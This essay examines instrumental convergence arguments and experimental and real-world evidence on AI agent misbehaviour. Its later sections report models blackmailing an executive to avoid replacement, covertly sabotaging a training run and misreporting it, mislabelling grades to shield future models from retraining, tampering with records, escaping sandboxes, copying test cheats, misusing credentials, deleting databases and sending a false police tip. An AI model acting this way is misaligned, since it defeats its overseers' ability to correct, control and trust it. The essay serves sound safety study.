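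*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't neglecting any required step. This may be right about whether the agent has broken a rule of rationality. But an agent that plans ahead compares the future in which it keeps a goal with the one in which it drops it. It makes that comparison while it still has the goal, so it has Bostrom's reason not to change.

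A more serious limit is Bostrom's own condition that his argument applies only to a system with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified goal at the top. He doubted that people meet this condition, since evolution left them with competing drives that come and go, and he thought the argument was a good reason to build machines that do meet it. Developers instead trained neural networks, and nobody can read a network's goal from its weights. The network may have many tendencies, some of which appear only in certain situations, which makes it more like people as Bostrom described them than like his paperclip maker.

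His reassurance and his warning are both weaker as a result. A trained network's tendencies, whether harmful or helpful, might fade with further training, or when a user words a request differently, without the system doing anything to protect them. Bostrom's argument also concerns what a system would choose, but developers can adjust a model's weights without its agreement. The argument would matter more for a system that knew it was in training and could affect the result through its behavior.

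### How training produces goals nobody chose

Developers choose the score used to train a model, but the model can get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an older experiment in which an agent was supposed to water tomatoes. Its score rose as it saw fewer dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any, and stopped watering. This doesn't require any wish to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior leads to a high score, and wearing the bucket scored better than watering.

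A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Another agent in Thorstad's paper was trained to open chests with keys. It learned two goals, collecting keys and opening chests, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because what the system learned fits the training examples but leads to the wrong behaviour in new ones.

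Nobody would notice an unintended goal in time if it led to the same behaviour in training as the intended one. Suppose that a training level has three keys and ten chests, and each key opens one chest. An agent that wants only open chests will pick up three keys and open three chests, and so will an agent that also wants keys. They get identical scores, so training doesn't favour either. The difference shows only on a level with ten keys and three chests, where the second agent keeps picking up keys it can't use. A better scoring rule would have fixed the tomato agent, but to fix the key collector, the developers would have needed to think of the new situation and include it in training.

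Thorstad doubts that mistakes of this kind grow into catastrophes. He points out that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree, and that one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is no threat. He also thinks language models are much less prone to crude errors than the simple agents in these experiments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model, and it refused on the grounds that a cure is meant to prevent suffering.

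GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that people no longer have to spell out every exception, as they would for the hospital's system, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do. A student who can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat when the exam is hard and nobody is looking. GPT-4o was asked about an imaginary case, where it lost nothing by refusing. An agent that has trained for a long time on finished tasks may have learned both what people want and which shortcuts score well, and its answer to a question doesn't show which of the two will determine its next action.

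### Why different goals can lead to the same steps

The tomato agent and the key collector had trivial goals, which look dangerous only if a capable system would do dangerous things to achieve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the argument through two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he listed were surviving, keeping one's goals, improving one's own mind, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

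Survival is the clearest case. A machine can't fetch the coffee, make paperclips or cure cancer if it is switched off, so it may act to keep running even though nobody gave it a survival instinct and it doesn't fear death. In Samuel's terms, this would be a subsidiary intention, which the machine derives from the goal it already has.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that picks whatever gives the best result on average, and measures its power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. An agent that survives can still do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds options without removing any. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose a path that adds options in this way. The tendency to seek money, energy and computing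 power is stronger. If these resources improve an agent's chances whatever its goal, practically every agent will prefer to have them and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an extreme example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, in which a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, with everyone on it, into computer hardware. The proof is the machine's only goal. For an agent with other goals, more hardware can be useful but not worth what the agent would have to give up to get it.

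Critics think the instrumental convergence thesis owes much of its appeal to being vague about what "useful" means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow notes that if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful for any goal. But free birthday candles are useful in that sense too, and nobody expects a superintelligence to seek them out.

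### Counting the outcomes

The best-known attempt to prove this intuition starts by counting outcomes. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while a machine that stays on can reach any one of three others. People know nothing about the machine's goal, so they treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them and another outcome comes first in 18, so a machine that pursues the outcome it ranks first will stay on in three cases out of four. If it could reach 99 outcomes by staying on, it would do so in 99 cases out of 100.

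Turner and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea that doesn't require all goals to be equally likely at the start. They take any set of rewards and reassign them among the outcomes. Suppose a machine values shutdown at 10 and three other outcomes, which it can reach only by staying on, at 3, 2 and 1. It will shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign these four values, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Swapping rewards pairs each goal that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, and some goals that favour staying on are left over.

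Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They kept the maze and the ghosts but replaced the usual score with arbitrary rewards. A player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen forever, whereas a living player can reach thousands of other situations, so staying alive is best for most ways of assigning the rewards. They inferred that agents of this kind would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

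The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best possible course of action.
- Its world has a finite number of states, and it can observe all of them.
- In the part about shutdown, it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so a brief reward along the way counts for nothing.
- Shutdown is one state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to other lasting outcomes.
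- "Most" goals means most of the ways of swapping the rewards around, with each counted once.

No real agent finds the best course of action in every situation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, therefore covers a range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to ones that learn from experience or choose at random. Its result depends on whether a decision-maker is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more of the outcomes involve staying on, more of the settings will lead to those outcomes. The result doesn't require a perfect agent, but it is still about most settings, and training doesn't pick settings at random.

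### Is a random goal a fair guess?

Turner and colleagues recognised this difficulty, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some of the swapped versions are less likely than others. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each crime added to the list increases the share of possible swaps that favour crime. But a longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values weren't assigned at random.

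Training doesn't select goals at random either. Thorstad suggests that a superintelligence with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. This is harder to accept, because although training shapes values as upbringing does, it steered the tomato agent towards the bucket. If training favours some goals, people need to know which ones before they can feel reassured.

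The count also depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move among but never leave. If Dreamland contains nine lasting outcomes and the waking world three, a random ranking puts the best outcome in Dreamland in three cases out of four. Someone who used this reasoning to predict that a machine would try to keep operating would now predict that it would choose Dreamland.

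A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remove. They would more naturally reply that a clever machine would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But then the prediction depends on what the machine cares about rather than on the number of outcomes.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before that time is up sets it back. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't need random goals or any assumption about how goals are distributed. That seems a better foundation than the count. The argument also shows the limits of the incentive to avoid shutdown. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has a reason to keep running until the milk arrives, but no reason to improve its mind or hoard resources first, since that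 would only delay the milk. After the delivery, it has no reason to keep running.

Even before the delivery, the agent has little to lose from a shutdown if another robot would bring the milk just as fast. The incentive to avoid shutdown is therefore strongest for goals that are never finished and that nobody else would pursue. Nobody else is likely to pursue a goal that a system picked up by accident in training, because the people who switch the system off don't intend to continue with it.

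### From an incentive to an action

*The Veto Variable* concedes that its argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what an agent will do. Much of the dispute about instrumental convergence concerns this gap between having an incentive and acting on it. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that we can't conclude that a superintelligence would get rich just because it could do so easily, since saying it would give up little by doing so already assumes something about what it wants. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop in order to conquer anyone.

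Gallow's theorems show that little follows from random desires alone. Such desires are as likely to favour one complete plan as any other. Staying switched on is more likely because more of the plans involve it. In a game he describes, an agent can take today's prize and stop, or wait to see tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait, so the agent will very probably wait. To this extent, Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues.

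But he denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. The example is artificial, because in most real situations a dead agent has fewer choices than a living one. But it shows that the theory gives reason to expect caution only when caution keeps more options open.

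Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. An action whose result is certain may lead to the agent's favourite outcome, whereas a gamble mixes good outcomes with bad ones and is rarely the best choice. In one illustration with three actions, agents choose the most predictable about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent. He doubts that this helps Bostrom's case, since an agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will do afterwards.

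An action can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. If someone asks you to pick a number between one and a billion, you are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you probably won't say either. In the same way, a superintelligence might be more likely to attack humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to attack.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on this subject tend to merge: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will therefore tend to pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Each claim is much stronger than the one before, and an argument for catastrophe needs the last. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point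 about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These comparisons are reassuring about agents that have several values, including some concern for people. They don't help with an agent that has a single goal, and they help less as an agent becomes stronger, since states leave their rivals alone partly because war is expensive and they might lose. Tarsney's results also suggest that there is more reason to worry about stronger agents. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal often can't say which option gives it more power. In those cases, instrumental convergence makes no prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that power would let it bring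 about almost any outcome, including nearly everything its other options offered. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind than that of an agent that books flights.

### Trained models and the characters they play

Turner now criticizes applying his theorem to trained models, because it treats the reward as the agent's goal. In training, the reward determines how the weights change after an attempt, and the finished network need not have reward as its goal or even represent it. The key collector, for example, collected keys even though it was rewarded for opening chests. Turner also came to agree with a critic that thinking about optimal agents had been misguided, though he still finds the theorems interesting as mathematics about planning.

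In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) saw too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity on their own, unless someone set them to work on large-scale tasks. He was still concerned about people deliberately building agents, misuse by states and the concentration of power. The exception for large-scale tasks has become important because companies now build agents to do them.

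On another view, a language model doesn't pursue goals at all. It learned by predicting text that people wrote, much of it conversation and fiction, so it produces what a character, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate, would be likely to write next. It has no more stake in what the character wants than an actor playing Macbeth has in the crown, and it plays a different character if the text begins differently. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Bostrom wrote about agents with a top goal and still deny that it applies to ChatGPT.

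This is plausible for a model that only writes text. Tarsney agrees that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but he points out that people turn them into agents by giving them an objective and software that carries out the models' plans. An actor who plays Macbeth with a real dagger can kill someone without wanting to be king. If we can best predict the system by asking what its character wants, then it has interests in Dennett's sense for as long as it plays that character.

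The character may even make the system safer. Most people in human writing have scruples and care about more than one thing, and GPT-4o's refusal fits that pattern better than it fits a machine with a single goal. But human writing also includes employees who lie to keep their jobs and many stories about computers that won't let anyone switch them off. Training on finished tasks then adds habits that don't come from any character, as in the bucket example. Researchers can't tell from these arguments which of these patterns an agent will follow when someone is about to replace it, but they can set up that situation and observe what the agent does.

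## What do AI agents decide in controlled tests?

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what agents do when their employer is about to replace them. The researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies, where each could read company email and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the emails that the company planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude wrote to him, threatening to send details of the affair to the board and others unless he cancelled the wipe.

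VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even when nobody was threatening to replace them.

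The instrumental convergence thesis seems to explain only some of the blackmail. In one variation, the company was replacing the model with a better one that had the same goal. That should have removed most of the incentive, but models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they distrusted the replacement, which fits the thesis. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which sounds more like dialogue from a film about AI.

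The study's main weakness is its contrived scenario. The agent found a threat, a deadline and a means of blackmail in the same mailbox, and the researchers had left out the human checks and monitoring that a company could use. They said they had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. Still, even when the researchers told the models outright not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate was 37 per cent, down from 96 per cent.

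### How later models did

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in this test. The company now thinks that earlier models' behaviour came mostly from the text they first learned from, and that later training failed to discourage it. That later training was almost entirely chat without tools, so it didn't teach the models how to behave as agents.

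Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very close to the test, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma, worked equally well. This is encouraging, because a model that improves on situations unlike its training examples has probably learned something more general than the answers to one test.

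A perfect score means less if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic declined to publish full results for these scenarios, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes from its report on Haiku 4.5. The model's output often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic didn't trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

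*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much test recognition affects a model's behaviour. Researchers found the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. It is hard to verify that the suppression worked properly. If it did, test recognition was hiding some bad behaviour, but most of the improvement since Opus 4, which had a blackmail rate of 96 per cent, was real.

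### Four failures from the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. They thought of jobs in which an agent could do damage, and had an AI auditor play the agent's users and coworkers in a simulation. They then read the transcripts and picked out the clearest cases. To estimate how common each failure was, they ran most scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes. They note that they had adjusted the scenarios to particular models until something went wrong, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had found a scenario in which it fails.

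They describe four kinds of failure:

- **Covert sabotage.** In a fictional project at an AI company, researchers were about to train a model in a way that Gemini 3.1 Pro thought would remove its ability to withdraw consent. Gemini objected, and the project leader overruled it. It then secretly altered the run so that the training had no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning.
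- **Assisting fraud.** The founder of a failing start-up had paid himself 35,000 dollars. GPT-5.5 helped him send investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a company file.
- **Motivated mislabelling.** Claude models that were supposed to grade another model's behaviour gave the wrong grade on purpose, because they disliked what the right one would lead to.
- **Coaching a person to leak.** Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a false safety result. After the management told it to drop the matter, it supplied a hesitant junior employee with evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders.

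Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 attempts and hid it in 11. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid anything, and it did so once. Many of them also blocked or changed the run without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 attempts. In the fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once. The researchers could not reliably count the subtler coaching.

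The fraud case differs from the others because the model did what its user asked, which can also be harmful. GPT-5.5's behavior varied between runs. It helped the founder in one, refused to send the notice in another, and in a third warned the investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop. Any one of these runs would have been a poor guide to what the model would do in the next.

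Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, the models in the other three scenarios acted on values that many people share, such as honesty about safety and respect for a refusal. But good motives don't make an unauthorized action safe, since the agent may have misunderstood the situation. The agent could have refused openly, which would have left the decision to people who could check its reasons.

### A test that changed one sentence

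The mislabelling experiment is the most informative of the four because it compares nearly identical conditions. Each model read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether that model had complied. The right answer was always no. In one condition, the instructions added that transcripts marked as non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. In another, the transcripts marked as compliant would be used for this purpose. There were 18 transcripts, and each model made 90 judgements per condition.

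Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time when the right one would have trained the refusals away, but 16.7 per cent of the time when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the models must have been responding to the consequences of their answers. When given an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7 per cent.

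This is closer than blackmail to Bostrom's argument that a system will try to keep its goals, though the goals at stake were those of future models. Some of the models described those future models as versions of themselves. In one case, Opus 4.8 wrote that the honest label would mean "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". None of this behavior required the kind of single top goal Bostrom had in mind.

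Models from other developers gave the wrong label much less often, between 1 and 15 per cent of the time in the same condition. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose to test refusals concerning surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, issues that tend to influence Claude models, and hadn't searched as hard for issues that might influence the others.

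### Cheating in teams

Many agents will come across a task they can't finish honestly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments, each with a plan and predictions fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session separately, so an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times.

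Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, where agents could see one another's earlier work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

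An agent that sees an accepted cheat may conclude that cheating is allowed, or may just learn how to do it. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96 per cent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but 68 per cent did when they were also told that an audit had reversed the decision. So permission matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most agents copied the cheat even when told of the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

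Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent where honest agents kept quiet, but ended at 12 per cent where they posted warnings. But none of the 3,055 agents given a second programming problem cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

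The experiments are also limited because one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, and because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. But the rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

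Even so, the result suggests that it can be hard to predict how an agent will act in a team from tests of that agent alone. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have concluded that it seldom cheats, and would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

### How widely systems differ

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skills, counting any action outside the task or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are probably underestimates, since the automated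 monitor may have missed some cases.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a good deal. Figures from December 2026 support this. The security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. All of these systems were in use at the same time, so building capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to high rates of cheating.

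iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia, but it doesn't seem to have favoured Nvidia, whose open models were among the worst. A bigger reason for caution is that 25 scenarios can't cover much of what agents do. Opus 5.5, the model that never cheated in Vaid's tests, cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs.

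Low rates can also mislead. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for very nearly zero, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. Suppose an agent meets 100 such chances and the tested rate applies independently to each. The probability that it cheats at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

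for a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about 0.98 for a rate of 4.1 per cent. Real chances to cheat aren't independent and most are probably less tempting than the ones in a test, so this is only an illustration. But a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some cheating even from the best of them.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several cyber-security tests in which its models had attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic named two tendencies behind these incidents, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could do harm).

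Anthropic built simulations of similar situations to find out how common such behaviour was. In one, a model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into practice computers, but the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful act by the model, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another simulation, a model had to do an ordinary programming job that it couldn't finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it worked.

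| Claude model | Severely harmful action (% of runs) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both simulations, although its figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 in both, but on severe harm they were no better than several older models. The absolute rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often agents face impossible tasks in ordinary use.

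A third simulation gave models the chance to carry out a simplified version of an attack that another company's agents had made. None of the eight models in the table did so, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the suspicion that rewarding cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour.

### Why reasons are hard to read

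Researchers often look for a model's reasons in the text it writes while it works. AISI found this unreliable because models often didn't mention their cheating in that text. When AISI asked them about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

During one incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as real. It could read the evidence correctly, but didn't once it was committed to a plan.

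It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic restarted the run from a point just before a harmful decision and added signs that the surroundings were real. The share of cases in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it made the harmful decision about as often as before. Because its stated belief made so little difference to what it did, the belief looks more like an excuse than a reason. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

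Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by changing one thing and observing how the model behaves. Vaid trusts the effect of the labels more than the agents' explanations, and the mislabelling results would hold even if the models had written no explanations. Such experiments can show what affects a decision, but not whether the model feels anything.

### Models that recognise a test

In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude seemed to behave better when it recognised a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it classified the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it classified it as a test. If models always behaved better when they recognised a test, researchers could treat every measured rate of misbehaviour as a minimum.

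Anthropic's cyber simulations show the reverse. In every run in which a model did something severely harmful, it had said that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. It was right, so its actions don't necessarily show how it would treat real people, just as shooting a character in a video game doesn't show how a player would. The danger is that a model may mistake a real situation for a simulation.

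Both comparisons sort runs by what the model wrote, and a model that has already chosen an action may describe its situation in a way that justifies it. Lynch and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing main cases in which the model never mentioned a test. They also checked whether suspicion of a test was associated with sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

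Test recognition is less of a problem for comparisons within a test. If Claude recognises the mislabelling task as a test, it presumably does so whichever consequence the instructions describe, so recognition alone can't easily explain a fall from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The same reasoning applies to Vaid's labels. The percentages might differ in real work, but recognition is less likely to explain the direction of the effect.

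Researchers can also start from a real incident. In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of a test in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. In Anthropic's September experiments on a different incident, however, the model always abandoned its original plan when told unmistakably that the system was real.

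The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but not on why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two explanations, that the newer models were trained better or that they are better at recognising tests. The scores would look the same in either case. A model that has learned better habits should keep them on real systems, but one that has only learned to recognise tests might behave worse there.

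## What have AI agents done unasked in the real world?

Since 2024, users, governments and AI companies have reported many unsanctioned actions by AI agents on real systems, meaning actions that nobody asked for or permitted. The people and databases involved were also real, but the reports are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody varied one thing at a time and many of the details come from the companies that built the agents.

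### Lost files and invented answers

In the simplest cases, someone gives an agent access to a computer and it makes changes they didn't want. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which an agent working on the computer of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made changes to the system that he hadn't intended and left the computer unusable. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back.

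A year later the same thing happened to many more people. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry attributes the losses to the model misinterpreting what users had asked for and allowed, but an AI system wrote that explanation from press coverage, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

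Some unauthorised actions are harder for a user to notice than a lost database. One user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the agent found login credentials on one machine, copied them to another and restarted the job. Nobody had authorised it to use the credentials, but a user who checked only that the job was running would not have noticed.

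Researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents to see how often the agents weakened the testing or review of their own work without permission, or made the work sound more complete than it was. In the public collection of sessions they used, 1.9 per cent of sessions had severe cases of weakened testing or review, and 1.8 per cent had severe cases of overstating how complete the work was.

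One agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product and record the answers, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen replies came back empty. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from.

At a rate of 1.9 per cent, a programmer who ran ten sessions every working day would see a severe case of weakened checks about once a week. This estimate is rough because the researchers used an AI model to judge the sessions, and people who share their sessions publicly may not be typical. The study also covered only two kinds of misbehaviour. It is still the best evidence here about ordinary use, because the researchers also counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

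### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. On 18 July the agent filled in the tip form and sent it. The page hadn't described a suspect, but the message included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", which The Business Times quotes in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

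The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police, who had not known about it until then, called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had tried to prevent harm by telling the agent not to log in, create accounts, share personal information or submit anything destructive. It didn't forbid the agent to submit forms, evidently because nobody had foreseen that one might go to homicide detectives. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's provisional view that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, since the agent left the name and contact fields blank and had nothing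 to gain. But if the tip had got through, detectives could have wasted time on it whatever the agent's intent.

Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it did not outwit anyone. A person with ordinary common sense would have known not to press the button. The incident shows how a mediocre agent can be hard to predict when it can act anywhere on the internet.

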